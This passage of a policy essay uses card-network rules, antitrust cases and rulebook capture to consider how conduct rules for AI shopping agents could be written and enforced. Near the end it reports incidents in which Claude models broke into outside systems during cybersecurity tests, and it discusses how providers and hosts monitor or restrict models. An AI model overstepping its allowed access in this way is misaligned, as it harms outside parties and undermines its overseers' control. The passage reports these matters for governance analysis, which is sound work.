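Cards remain widely used in Europe under caps on interchange fees, so high default fees are not necessary to the product. Lower fees leave issuers less money for rewards and may lead them to charge cardholders more. These effects concern who should pay for the system, and a network that sets the fee for thousands of competing banks is not a neutral judge of that question.

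### The US merchants' settlement

The main American case over these fees is still unresolved after 21 years. The *Superseding and Amended Class Settlement Agreement* (2025) traces it to a complaint that merchants filed in June 2005. The claims for past damages settled for about $5.5 billion. Robbins Geller, a law firm that represented the merchants, reports that a court approved that settlement in December 2019, after an appeals court had overturned approval of an earlier deal. In the dispute over the rules themselves, a judge rejected a $30 billion agreement in 2024, and the parties signed a new one in November 2025.

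Visa (2026) lists these terms:

- Shops could choose separately whether to accept commercial, premium consumer and standard consumer credit cards.
- They would have more freedom to add a surcharge for credit cards.
- The average interchange rate on credit cards would fall by 0.1 percentage points for five years.
- The posted rate on standard consumer cards could not exceed 1.25% during the agreement.

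The average fee on a $100 purchase would fall by 10 cents. The cap on a standard card would be $1.25 for the same purchase, compared with about 30 cents in the EU.

According to Radar Digital's *Visa and Mastercard back US$ 38 billion settlement*, economists hired by the plaintiffs estimated that the settlement would save merchants $38 billion through 2031. The article cites $118.8 billion in US interchange fees for Visa and Mastercard in 2025. Spread over five years, the estimated annual saving is about 6% of the 2025 fees.

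Judge Brian Cogan gave the settlement preliminary approval in June 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval* (2026). He called the choice between card types "arguably, the central relief", Payments Dive reported. He also warned merchants that they might lose at trial, because they would have to show harm to competition in the market as a whole.

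Walmart objects that the agreement offers large chains no meaningful relief. According to PYMNTS, it also complains that shops would still have to accept every issuer's cards and would give up antitrust claims for eight years. AI changes faster than payments, so a similar waiver in a settlement over rules for agents could protect a rule from antitrust claims long after the technology had changed.

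Cogan held the final hearing on 16 November 2026 and did not announce a decision. The court had received more than a thousand objections. If he rejects the settlement, the case could go to trial in 2027. If he approves it, an appeal is likely, as *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants* (Adams, 2026) reported after the preliminary ruling.

### Steering and *Ohio v. American Express*

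Card networks also used to forbid shops from steering customers towards cheaper cards, for example by offering a discount or stating a preference. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Visa, Mastercard and American Express over these bans. Visa and Mastercard settled, and a 2011 court order prohibited several of their restrictions. American Express fought the case and won in the Supreme Court in 2018, by five votes to four.

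The majority held that card networks operate a two-sided market. A network can't sell a transaction to a merchant without selling one to a cardholder at the same time, and each side gains when the other grows. The Court therefore treated the transaction as one product. Its price is roughly what the merchant pays minus what the cardholder receives in rewards.

Suppose a network raises the merchant's fee on a $100 purchase from $2.40 to $2.60 and uses the extra money to raise the cardholder's reward from $1.00 to $1.20. The merchant pays 20 cents more, but the combined price (the fee minus the reward) is still $1.40. Evidence about merchants' fees alone therefore can't show that the combined price rose. The government had to show that the combined price was above the competitive level, that there were fewer transactions, or that competition had suffered in some other way. It showed only that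 American Express had raised merchants' fees, and the number of card transactions had grown.

Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent argued that services to merchants and services to cardholders are complements, like petrol and tyres, and so do not belong in one market. He also cited direct evidence of harm. Discover had tried to win business by charging merchants less, but gained little because the bans stopped merchants from steering customers to its cards.

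The dissent seems stronger on that point, because a steering ban removes a rival's main reason to cut its fee. The majority's calculation also leaves out people who pay cash. If the shop raises all its prices to cover the extra 20 cents, cash customers pay part of the increase and receive no reward.

Bans on steering, where a merchant encourages customers to use another card, are hard to defend as necessary, since Visa and Mastercard still operate without many of theirs. American Express had a better case for keeping its own. It attracted cardholders with generous rewards funded by higher merchant fees, so a shop that persuaded them to use another card at the till would benefit from customers American Express had paid to attract. But this argument shows only that a ban helps one business model, not that a card network needs one.

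AI agents could bring the same dispute to the buyer's side. A shopping agent could compare payment methods at every purchase and choose the cheapest, which few people bother to do. A network rule against this would restrain competition more than a ban on merchants' signs at the till did. Mastercard's ban on rewarding wallet users for making another card their default is a step toward such a rule.

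A company whose agents connect shoppers with shops might use the Court's reasoning about two-sided platforms to defend its rules. The Court limited that reasoning to platforms that sell a single, simultaneous transaction to both sides, so a provider of agents that only write software probably could not rely on it.

### Exclusivity, by rule and by contract

Visa and Mastercard once barred their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. In *United States v. Visa* (2003), a federal appeals court held that this violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The court stressed that about 20,000 competing banks had agreed through Visa and Mastercard not to deal with two rival networks. American Express and Discover had found almost no US banks to issue their cards.

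The networks argued that exclusivity kept their members loyal. The court rejected this argument because Visa and Mastercard let the same banks issue both their brands, and neither network had failed. Exclusivity is harder to defend as necessary than the other rules that merchants and governments have challenged, because it restricts only what members do with other networks.

The Justice Department's current case concerns contracts that allegedly achieve something similar. It sued Visa in September 2024, alleging that Visa had monopolised the US market for debit networks. Judge Koeltl (2025) refused to dismiss the case in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, but at that stage he had to accept the allegations as true.

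According to the complaint, Visa handles about 60% of US debit transactions and has routing contracts with more than 180 of its largest merchants and acquirers. These companies must send Visa at least 90% of the payments that another network could carry. If they fall short, Visa can charge its full list price on every payment, including those that no other network can carry. Such payments allegedly make up about 45% of Visa's in-person debit transactions and a larger share online.

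In a hypothetical example, a shop has one million Visa debit payments a month, 450,000 of which can go only to Visa. Visa's list price is 10 cents per payment, and its discounted price is 6 cents. A rival network offers 4 cents. If the shop stays with Visa, it pays $60,000. If it moves 200,000 payments to the rival, it loses the discount and pays Visa $80,000 and the rival $8,000. To match the $60,000 total, the rival would have to pay the shop 10 cents for each of those payments. Even if the rival won all 550,000 payments open to competition, it could charge no more than about 2.7 cents each.

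Visa argued that the alleged market was implausible because it left out bank transfer systems such as ACH. Koeltl disagreed, partly because the complaint alleged that those systems lack chargebacks, payment guarantees for merchants and fraud protection for all parties. The protections in a card rulebook thus help define the market that Visa allegedly monopolised. They benefit customers but also make the network harder to replace. A rulebook that protected the users of AI agents could have the same effects.

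The government also alleges that Visa paid potential competitors not to compete. Apple allegedly agreed not to develop payment technology meant to compete with Visa, under a deal that gave Apple reduced fees and payments worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023. An agent provider that can pay by bank transfer is also a potential competitor, so Visa would face a similar legal risk if it registered an agent only on the condition that the agent paid mostly with Visa cards.

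Payments Dive reported in August 2026 that a judge had extended the deadline for gathering evidence in the case to 29 January 2027 and that a trial seemed likely in 2028. Cardholders and merchants have brought similar suits. Koeltl ruled that they could seek an order to change Visa's conduct but could not seek damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Visa Escapes Federal Damages Claims From Cardholders, Merchants* (2025).

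Senators Dick Durbin and Roger Marshall have also proposed a direct remedy in the Credit Card Competition Act, first introduced in 2022 and reintroduced in January 2026. The bill would require the largest card-issuing banks to enable at least two unaffiliated networks on each credit card, including at least one other than Visa or Mastercard.

An earlier law imposed a similar requirement on debit cards, which offers some evidence of how well this might work. The complaint alleges that Visa's share of debit volume fell from about 63% in 2011 to 56% in 2012, when the requirement took effect, and that Visa regained it within a few years. If Visa's routing contracts explain the recovery, as the government alleges, requiring a second network on each credit card would help little unless the law also restricted such contracts.

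### The chip-card liability shift as alleged collusion

Merchants have also used antitrust law against a rule meant to reduce fraud. Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover all began the US chip-card liability shift on 1 October 2015. In March 2016 two Florida merchants, one of them B&R Supermarket, sued the four networks for conspiring to impose the change.

A shop that bought a chip terminal in time could still bear the fraud losses until the networks certified its system, and the merchants alleged that many waited months. A briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City also notes that merchants who had upgraded could remain liable because of delays outside their control.

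Firms may lawfully adopt the same policy if each decides alone. Judge Alsup (2016), in *B & R Supermarket, Inc., et al v. Visa, Inc. et al*, therefore looked for signs of an agreement, and found enough to let the claims against the networks proceed:

- Visa's chief executive had said that the networks got issuers, acquirers and merchants "in a room" to plan the change.
- In other countries, the networks had mostly used different dates, and some had offered merchants concessions such as lower interchange fees.
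- The bans on steering were about to end in the United States, so a network that moved first risked losing business to cards with easier terms.
- No network tried to win merchants by delaying the change, although Discover in particular had much to gain.

The networks replied that a common date avoided confusion for merchants and vulnerability for the networks. Alsup thought this explanation might persuade a jury, but that it did not make the merchants' account implausible.

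The networks' defence justifies a common technical standard for chips, since shops would otherwise need a different terminal for each brand. But the experience abroad suggests that the networks didn't need a common date or an identical penalty. A rulebook for AI agents could likewise set one format for signed mandates but let each company decide when to require it and what to charge agent providers that don't use it.

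In September 2024 another judge rejected the networks' bid to win the case without a trial. MLex's *Visa, Mastercard, Amex, Discover must face US antitrust case over fraudulent charges* (2024) reports that she found evidence of a common motive and of actions that seemed to go against each network's interest. The networks had argued that any analysis must follow the two-sided reasoning of the American Express case. They then settled for $231.7 million. Payment Expert (2025) puts Visa's share at $119.7 million and Mastercard's at $79.8 million, and reports that they denied wrongdoing.

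The settlement received final approval in April 2026, according to *Credit Card Chip Settlement*, a page by the merchants' lawyers, Robbins LLP. It covers chargebacks from the first two years of the shift. The court never decided whether the networks had broken the law (Digital Transactions, 2026). The case therefore does not make a coordinated liability shift illegal, but it shows that a rule with a genuine security purpose can still lead to ten years of litigation and a large settlement.

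Alsup dismissed the claims against the issuing banks, because merely adopting a network's rules does not amount to conspiracy. He also dismissed EMVCo, the body that writes the chip standard, because the merchants had not identified anything it did to bring about the shift. These rulings are encouraging for an organisation that only writes technical standards for agents, and for a company that only follows its rules.

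The position of members that help govern such an organisation is less clear. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute over Visa's and Mastercard's rules on cash machine fees, to decide whether following an association's rules and holding governance rights in it is enough to allege a conspiracy. It dropped the case in November 2016 without deciding the question (SCOTUSblog, *Visa, Inc. v. Stoumbos*). A federal judge has since dismissed a long-running class action by machine owners over such rules (Law360, *Visa, Mastercard Get ATM Fee Antitrust Case Tossed*).

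### When competitors expel a firm

An agreement among competitors to exclude a firm carries more antitrust risk than a common standard, because the competitors may simply want to get rid of the firm. In two cases, the Supreme Court set out how much fair procedure matters.

In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to the firms of Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas who was not a member. The exchange did not warn him and would not tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange had violated antitrust law. The exchange's duty under securities law to police its members might have excused a collective refusal to deal, but not one imposed without notice, an explanation or a chance to respond.

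*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers that expelled one member, Pacific, without notice or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits. The Court held that the lack of a hearing did not make the expulsion illegal per se. The per se rule could apply only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition. Otherwise, the rule of reason applied.

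Fair procedure therefore matters most when a statute gives the group a duty to regulate. Without such a statute, a court mainly asks how much the exclusion harms competition, and even a perfect hearing will not make a harmful exclusion lawful.

A third case, *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), involved a scheme that closely resembles certification for AI agents. A gas industry association tested burners and gave approved models a seal. Radiant, a manufacturer, alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for unapproved burners. A joint refusal of this kind makes an unapproved burner useless, whereas a seal alone mainly informs buyers. The Court allowed the claim to proceed.

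Antitrust law also limits the use of safety to justify restrictions on competition. An engineers' association forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. Courts could reject the same defence from AI companies that agreed to slow their releases or avoid undercutting one another on the ground that competition makes them careless.

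### Excluding an AI agent provider

Suppose five companies supply most of the AI models that agent providers build on, and one provider's agents keep bypassing websites' access controls. If each company investigates and drops the provider on its own, Section 1 does not apply because there is no agreement. A company with monopoly power could still face a claim under Section 2.

The companies could also share verified incident reports and let each member decide whether to drop a provider. This is safer than a joint ban but still carries some risk. If all five dropped the provider in the same week, a court might ask why none had kept a paying customer, much as Alsup asked why Discover had not acted differently from the other networks. Each company should decide without discussing it with the others and keep a record of its own reasons.

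The greatest risk comes from an agreement that all five will drop any provider that a common body excludes. The American Express ruling would probably offer little protection, because it concerned a network's terms for its merchants, and courts are more suspicious of agreements between competitors. The main question would be whether the provider could obtain a comparable model elsewhere, and either answer would create a serious difficulty for private governance of agents. If it could, the exclusion would probably be lawful but would deter little. If it could not, the threat would deter strongly, but the companies would control something essential for effective competition, which is the condition under which *Northwest* allows the per se rule.

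| Feature | Effect on the legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each member decides for itself | Lowers it most | Section 1 requires an agreement |
| Open, specific criteria that also apply to members | Lowers it | They make it harder to claim that members targeted a rival |
| Evidence of a particular danger, with a way back once the provider fixes it | Lowers it | The restriction lasts no longer than its reason |
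| Notice, reasons and an appeal | Lowers it somewhat | They help show good faith, but do not excuse harm to competition |
| Decision-makers who do not compete with the provider | Lowers it somewhat | They have less to gain, but members still agree to obey them |
| A general claim that competition makes AI unsafe | Does not lower it | The Supreme Court rejected this kind of defence in the engineers' case |
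| A common fee, penalty or start date | May raise it | It can look like price-fixing, as the liability shift did |

Letting each company decide for itself whether to suspend a provider leaves the provider's agents running until the last supplier acts, because the provider may switch to another model within hours of losing one. A short joint suspension in an emergency would be easier to justify than a permanent ban, especially if it covered only the dangerous function and ended automatically. It would still be an agreement between competitors, and the companies would need evidence that separate action was too slow.

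Mastercard's list of terminated merchants, which lets each acquirer decide whether to accept a listed merchant, is a useful model for longer exclusions. An equivalent list for agents could describe what each provider's agents did, how reliable the evidence is, and whether the provider has fixed the problem. A model company or website could then refuse the provider, impose stricter limits, or accept it with insurance. Many would probably refuse a provider with a bad record, so being listed would still be a penalty for misconduct. The list would deter misconduct less than a ban that bound every member, but a company with good reason to think a listing was wrong could still accept the provider.

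## Who writes the rules and whose interests they serve

Antitrust law applies when a rule harms competition, but a rule that doesn't harm competition can still be unfair to shops or customers. Capture means shaping rules to serve those the rules are meant to bind. The economist George Stigler accused public regulators of this in 1971. The charge is easier to make against payment networks, because their members have often written the rules themselves.

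Outside pressure can also change network rules, when campaigners, newspapers or officials want a network to cut off a business they object to. Remedies for capture usually give outsiders more influence, which can make this problem worse.

Capture can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a rule would move $20 million a year from 50 million customers to ten banks. Each bank would gain $2 million and each customer would lose 40 cents, so the banks have good reason to attend every meeting about the rule, while no customer has reason to read the draft.

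### Who decides

Nacha's direct members vote on changes to the ACH rules and elect its board. A bank pays Nacha $41,050 a year for direct membership, plus a one-time $10,000 contribution. That is about 2% of what each bank in the example would gain in a year. In its *Direct Member Flyer* (2021), Nacha also promises members early information about upcoming changes and a chance to influence them.

Nacha normally publishes proposed rules for comment before its members vote, so a gym or a consumer group can object. Companies that use ACH can also sit on an advisory board or join a discussion group for $2,500 to $8,500 a year, but neither gives them a vote on the rules. Nacha's 2026 guide to taking part has pages for banks, technology firms, companies and payment intermediaries, but none for consumer groups. Its advice to individuals is mostly about professional training.

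Visa and Mastercard set their rules without a vote of banks. Member banks owned both networks until the networks sold shares to the public, and both boards now consist mostly of independent directors, who answer to shareholders. Shareholders earn more when more payments cross the network, so managers need to please whoever can take payments elsewhere. An issuer can move its cards to a rival brand and a very large retailer can bargain, but a small online shop can do neither. In the case over cross-border interchange fees, the EU's courts doubted that the share sale had removed the banks' influence, and held that Mastercard and its banks still had a common interest in those fees.

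The card brands also control the PCI Security Standards Council, through its executive committee. Merchants, banks and processors that pay to join can comment on drafts and elect a board of advisers, but the brands make the final decision on the security standard. Merchants pay most of the cost of meeting that standard in their own shops.

A shop could break a rule that it had no way to read. Visa leaves competitive and security details out of its public rulebook. Mastercard's *Rules impacting processors and merchants* warns that the published documents may not be current, and that the official standards prevail wherever the two differ.

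### Rules that cost the members money

Some network rules clearly cost the members money, which would rarely happen if capture fully explained the rules. According to *Mastercard's New Scam Merchant Rules in 2026*, a guide by the payment company Corepay, Mastercard has required acquirers since 24 July to investigate a possible scam merchant within 72 hours. If the merchant is running a scam, the acquirer must immediately stop it from taking Mastercard payments, and so loses the fees. Nacha also acted against the interests of the large banks that originate most commercial ACH payments by tightening its limit on unauthorised returns and charging a fee for each one.

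Other rules fit the charge of capture well. Visa and Mastercard barred their members from issuing rival cards until a court stopped them. They also kept rules that left merchants and cardholders with almost all the increase in debit card fraud losses. Nacha's 2026 rules require banks to look for scams but not to refund the victims.

Most of the costly rules moved money between groups of banks. Receiving banks gained from Nacha's fee, and issuers gain when acquirers remove scam merchants sooner. Acquirers can also pass some of their costs on to merchants. The evidence of capture is stronger for rules that benefit all the banks at outsiders' expense. Similarly, AI agent providers would probably agree fairly easily on rules for disputes among themselves but resist any duty to compensate outsiders whose websites their agents damaged.

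### Adult content after 2020

Outside pressure has worked mainly through the networks' concern for their reputation. After public outrage led Visa and Mastercard to suspend payments on Pornhub in December 2020, Mastercard wrote new standards for every adult site that took its cards. *Protecting our network, protecting you* (Verdeschi, 2021) announced them for Mastercard in April 2021 as a way to keep illegal content off the network. Acquirers had to certify that each site could monitor, block and take down such content. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, praised the standards (Catholic News Agency, 2021).

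The standards also affected lawful content. ACLU's *How Mastercard is Endangering Sex Workers*, a petition page from the American Civil Liberties Union, lists some of the requirements:

- Sites must approve all content before publication.
- They must keep records of every performer's age and identity.
- They must forbid certain search terms.

The ACLU argues that the policy restricts speech and harms performers' livelihoods without making the sites safer. The requirement for age and identity records is easier to justify than the ban on search terms because it directly concerns whether the people in a video were adults who had agreed to appear.

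When the ACLU complained to the FTC, Mastercard told 404 Media that allegations of bias against adult creators were untrue. It said it had shown its plans to experts in preventing child exploitation before introducing the standards, and had reviewed the programme with members of the adult content community "since then". Mastercard therefore seems to have written the standards before consulting the people whose income depended on them. In October 2021, as enforcement began, an advocacy group complained in Decriminalize Sex Work's *Mastercard Ignores Sex Worker Concerns* (2021) that Mastercard had not published the specific rules.

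Neither the standards nor the acquirers had stopped Mastercard payments to TrafficJunky, which sold advertising on Pornhub, but a lawsuit later did. In August 2022 Mastercard (2022) told banks to suspend its cards there because a court ruling had revealed revenue "outside of our view". Pressure from outsiders can correct a network that has ignored serious harm. Such pressure is harder to defend when the sales are lawful and nobody will admit to banning them.

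### Games removed from sale in 2025

In July 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other payment companies to stop serving gaming platforms that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Its letter is dated 11 July, according to 404 Media. Four days later Steam, Valve's large game shop, banned "certain kinds of adult content". On 23 July the smaller shop itch.io hid every game marked as adult from its search pages. The Independent found the letter ambiguous because it sometimes referred to games that "endorsed" sexual violence and sometimes to games that merely "featured" it.

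The companies disagree about who made the decision:

- **Mastercard** denied responsibility. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) states that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allows all lawful purchases.
- **Visa** reportedly replied to complaints that it does "not moderate content sold by merchants". GameGrin took this from an email that a Reddit user had posted, so it is weaker evidence than a public statement.
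- **Valve** blamed its payment processors and, indirectly, Mastercard. According to PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*, Valve said that processors had rejected its policy of selling legal games and "specifically cited" Mastercard's rule 5.12.7. Valve had asked to speak to Mastercard, which dealt only with the processors and their banks.
- **itch.io** said that its processors had put it under scrutiny. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), it explained that it was too small to "push back" and could not risk losing PayPal or Stripe, on which all its creators depended.
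- **Collective Shout** defended the result and the processors' right to choose. Its campaigns manager, Caitlin Roper, told TweakTown that losing access to such games was "a minor inconvenience, not a violation of a person's rights".

Rule 5.12.7 helps explain how Mastercard's and Valve's accounts could both be largely true. It forbids transactions that are illegal or that, in Mastercard's "sole discretion", may damage its goodwill. It also covers "patently offensive" material without serious artistic value, and anything else Mastercard considers unacceptable to sell under its name. The rule therefore allows Mastercard to forbid lawful sales, whatever its statement said about allowing them. An acquirer that breaks the rule can owe $200,000 for each merchant involved, or $2,500 a day only if it can show clearly that the sales began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice.

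An acquirer facing that rule may drop lawful sales without any order from Mastercard. Suppose a shop sells $5 million of adult games a year and its acquirer keeps 0.2%, or $10,000. If the acquirer sees a 5% chance of a $200,000 assessment, the expected cost is also $10,000, which cancels out what it earns from the games. A vaguer rule makes it harder for the acquirer to put that chance below 5%.

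The restrictions also spread well beyond the games that caused the complaint. itch.io had over two million product pages, could not rely on creators' own labels, and hid the adult pages without warning while it reviewed them. Some of these works were free and involved no card payment. GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025) reported about a week later that the free works were returning to search, while paid ones would take longer.

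A rulebook for AI agents with a similar clause would probably have similar effects. A provider that feared losing its access to payments could stop its agents from helping with a whole category of lawful tasks, and a user whose agent refused would have even less chance than Valve of finding out who made the decision. Mastercard is already extending the clause towards AI. The June 2026 edition of its rules lists the unauthorised synthetic depiction of a real person's likeness as an example of offensive material, which was not in the version PC Gamer quoted in 2025.

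### The executive order of August 2025

On 7 August 2025, within a week of Mastercard's statement, President Trump signed an order on debanking, the denial of banking services. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Guarantees Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025), the order aims to stop bank regulators from promoting policies that let banks refuse customers over their politics, religion or lawful business. It requires regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance and examination manuals. A bank examiner who warned that a customer might embarrass the bank could be putting outside pressure on it to refuse that customer.

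The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have since turned the instruction into a binding rule. They finalised it in April 2026, and it took effect on 9 June. Neither agency may now criticise or penalise a bank on the basis of reputation risk, according to the OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). The Federal Reserve had proposed similar limits on its own supervision in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

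These measures do little about what happened to Steam. Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) lists the agencies that the order probably covers. All of them supervise banks and credit unions, except one that supports small businesses. The April rule restrains regulators, so it does not stop a card network from acting on worries about its own reputation. Mastercard's rulebook of 2 June 2026 still has the brand-damage clause. An acquirer that serves an unpopular merchant therefore still risks a $200,000 assessment from Mastercard, even though it no longer has to fear criticism from the OCC.

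### The bodies now writing rules for agents

Several new groups are working on rules for purchases by AI agents. One is the Agentic Payments Alliance, which the stablecoin company Rain launched on 18 August 2026 with 26 founding members. According to Rain (2026), the founders will run the alliance and write its charter together. They expect to publish shared frameworks, test standards for agents' identity and authority, and lobby on regulation. Besides Visa and Mastercard, the founders are mostly payment processors, blockchain companies and suppliers of financial software. They include no retailer, consumer group or major developer of AI models.

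Rain's chief executive, Farooq Malik, said that no single company should decide how agents transact on someone's behalf, and that the decision should come from the platforms, the regulators and the innovators closest to how people use agents. His list leaves out the users themselves, and none of the founders is a regulator.

The Secure Technology Alliance, a trade association for digital security, opened its Agentic Trust and Commerce Forum two weeks earlier. The forum grew out of the U.S. Payments Forum, which had helped the industry adopt chip cards. Any organisation with a stake may join, and Secure Technology Alliance (2026) specifically invites AI companies, merchants, banks and policymakers. One of the forum's first questions is what counts as valid consumer authorisation for a purchase by an agent. The answer could determine who pays for an agent's mistakes, because a broader definition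 would shift losses from shops or agent providers to users.

Secure Technology Alliance's *Membership Information* shows how influence depends on the type of membership:

| Membership | Annual dues | Highest position open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | $14,000 to $30,000 | The board's executive committee |
| Principal | $4,000 to $16,000 | A voting seat on the board |
| General | $1,200 to $8,000 | A forum's steering committee |
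| Associate (public bodies, universities, industry associations) | $2,100 | Chair of a working committee |
| Individual | $1,200, or $50 for students | Member of a working committee |

Global payment networks must join at the $30,000 level. This raises money from those best able to pay, but it also makes them eligible for the top committee. A consumer group could probably join as a general member and stand for a steering committee, but not for the board.

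The parent forum's steering committee gives some idea of who would win such an election. U.S. Payments Forum's *US Payments Forum Announces 2026 Steering Committee* (2026) names 20 people. Four work for large merchants (Walmart, Target, Best Buy and Wendy's) and four for Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover. Most of the others come from banks, processors and equipment makers. None represents consumers, small shops or an AI developer. Secure Technology Alliance's *Member News* reports that the alliance formed a partnership with the Merchant Advisory Group in November, which strengthens the merchants' position without helping consumers.

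AI companies have more influence in other groups. At the FIDO Alliance, members from Google, OpenAI and the pharmacy chain CVS Health chair the group on how users delegate tasks to agents. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group on payments by agents, which is starting from technical drafts by Google and Mastercard. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) names eight companies behind another standard, including Walmart, Shopify and Stripe. EMVCo, which the major card networks own, is developing a way for shops and banks to see what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

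Companies with technical knowledge can reasonably write the first drafts. But once a card network makes a specification compulsory, the choices that matter to users will be hard to change.

### Comparing remedies

Visa and Mastercard have already tried outside directors as a remedy. These directors loosened the banks' formal control, but they answer to shareholders and have no particular duty to shops or cardholders. They also offer little protection from outside pressure, since bad headlines can hurt the share price. A non-profit rule-writer could make its outside directors more useful by giving them a duty to the public.

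Publishing the rules takes little effort and would have helped the performers affected by Mastercard's 2021 standards. But publishing a rule does little when the rule is vague. Valve could read rule 5.12.7 and still had no way to know which games it covered. A rulebook for agents should therefore list the uses it forbids. The rule-writer should be able to ban an unlisted use only as an emergency measure, which should expire unless the rule-writer adds that use to the list.

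Requiring written reasons seems the best protection against outside pressure. A network, acquirer or processor that demanded a restriction would have to tell the affected business what the problem was, which rule it broke and who made the decision. Under such a requirement, Mastercard would have had to either support or reject the processors' reading of its rule. Campaigners could still complain, and should be able to, but they would need to identify a breach. Writing reasons takes time, so a network might give full reasons only when it removes a lawful category of goods or excludes a business.

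The most direct way to counter capture is to give seats to the people the rules affect. The Faster Payments Council, a US industry body for instant payments, designed its board and voting structure to represent different kinds of stakeholder, according to FedPayments Improvement's *Operating Vision Document*. Voting rules matter as much as seats, because one consumer representative on a committee of 20 can lose every vote by 19 to 1. If a rule needed separate majorities of providers, merchants and users, users could block it, but providers could also block safeguards they considered too costly. Giving users a veto only over rules that move losses onto them would avoid much of that deadlock.

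Some affected people, such as website owners who have never dealt with an agent provider, will be hard to represent. Associations of publishers and of hosting companies might speak for them, and the rule-writer should waive those associations' dues. The Agentic Payments Alliance could still adopt such arrangements fairly easily, since it launched without a charter.

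## Where conduct rules for AI agents could be enforced

Agent providers will follow even a fair rulebook only if they lose something by breaking it. A payment network can cut off payments. Other gatekeeper companies can deny an agent a model, computing power, a place in an app store or access to websites, and some of them can see conduct that doesn't show up in a payment system.

### Five conditions for private enforcement

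The payment networks' record suggests that a private body can enforce rules of conduct if:

- Exclusion would cost its members a lot. Most shops can't afford to lose card payments, whereas Nacha's typical fine deters little by itself.
- The body knows who its members are and can recognise one that returns under a new name.
- It can see the conduct that its rules cover.
- People who suffer harm have a way to report it and a reason to bother, as a cardholder does when a successful dispute brings a refund.
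- Someone solvent answers for each member, as an acquirer answers for a shop.

Two studies from outside payments support most of this list. Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes how New York's diamond dealers often traded valuable stones on a spoken promise and took disputes to their own club's arbitrators instead of the courts. A dealer who refused to pay an award could lose his membership. Diamond exchanges in other countries would hear about it, which could end his career because he depended on his reputation everywhere he traded.

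The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water in *Governing the Commons* (1990). The arrangements that lasted had clear membership, close monitoring and penalties that rose with repeated offences. On some Spanish canals, farmers took water in turn, so the next farmer in line had good reason to watch the one before. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine. Nacha's fee for unauthorised debits similarly goes to the bank that returns them.

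Neither study gives much support to the fifth condition. Dealers and farmers had property, families and a reputation in one place, so they could usually be held responsible themselves. A new agent provider may have none of these. Both studies also concern harm among members, and a diamond club exists to protect diamond traders. Many of the people whom agents harm will not be members of any such group, so a gatekeeper would also have to take complaints from outsiders.

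### Five kinds of gatekeeper

The table shows how well each kind of gatekeeper meets these conditions. A model provider is a company that trains an AI model and sells access to it, often to the agent provider. An inference host runs models on its own computers for other people.

| Gatekeeper | Cost of exclusion | Identity of members | What it can see | Reports of harm | Who answers for a member |
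|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment networks | High for agents that buy | Good for registered providers | Payments only | Strong, through disputes | A bank, if the network assigns one |
| Model providers | High for closed models, low if a freely available model will do | Good for paying accounts | Every step the model takes | Weak, since outsiders rarely know which model acted | Usually only the customer |
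| Cloud and inference hosts | Moderate, since customers can move | Good for the customer, weak for the customer's users | Traffic, and the model's inputs and outputs if the host serves it | Moderate, through abuse complaints | Usually only the customer |
| App stores and operating systems | High for phone apps, low for agents on servers | Good for registered developers | Installation and permissions | Moderate from users, weak from outsiders | The developer |
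| Website infrastructure | Depends on how many sites refuse unidentified agents | Good for agents that sign their requests | Requests to participating sites | Potentially strong, since the site is often the victim | Nobody yet |

Model providers can see the most, but they can still miss serious incidents in their own records. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. A provider can evidently search its records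 at this scale, but Anthropic did so only after it knew that something had gone wrong. The transcripts also came from its own testing and research, and searching customers' transcripts as thoroughly would raise much harder privacy questions.

Hosts matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they run, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. That rating covers only whether the technology exists, and according to Ansari, it holds up when the host cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. Further training can remove the controls inside an open-weight model, but controls on the host's platform can survive.

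Ansari also discusses proposals for cloud companies to check their customers' identities as banks do. These mostly concern training large models, which involves a few big customers and long computing jobs. Agents send a constant stream of small automated requests, and monitoring each one intrudes far more on users. If an agent runs on its owner's computer, no cloud company hosts it.

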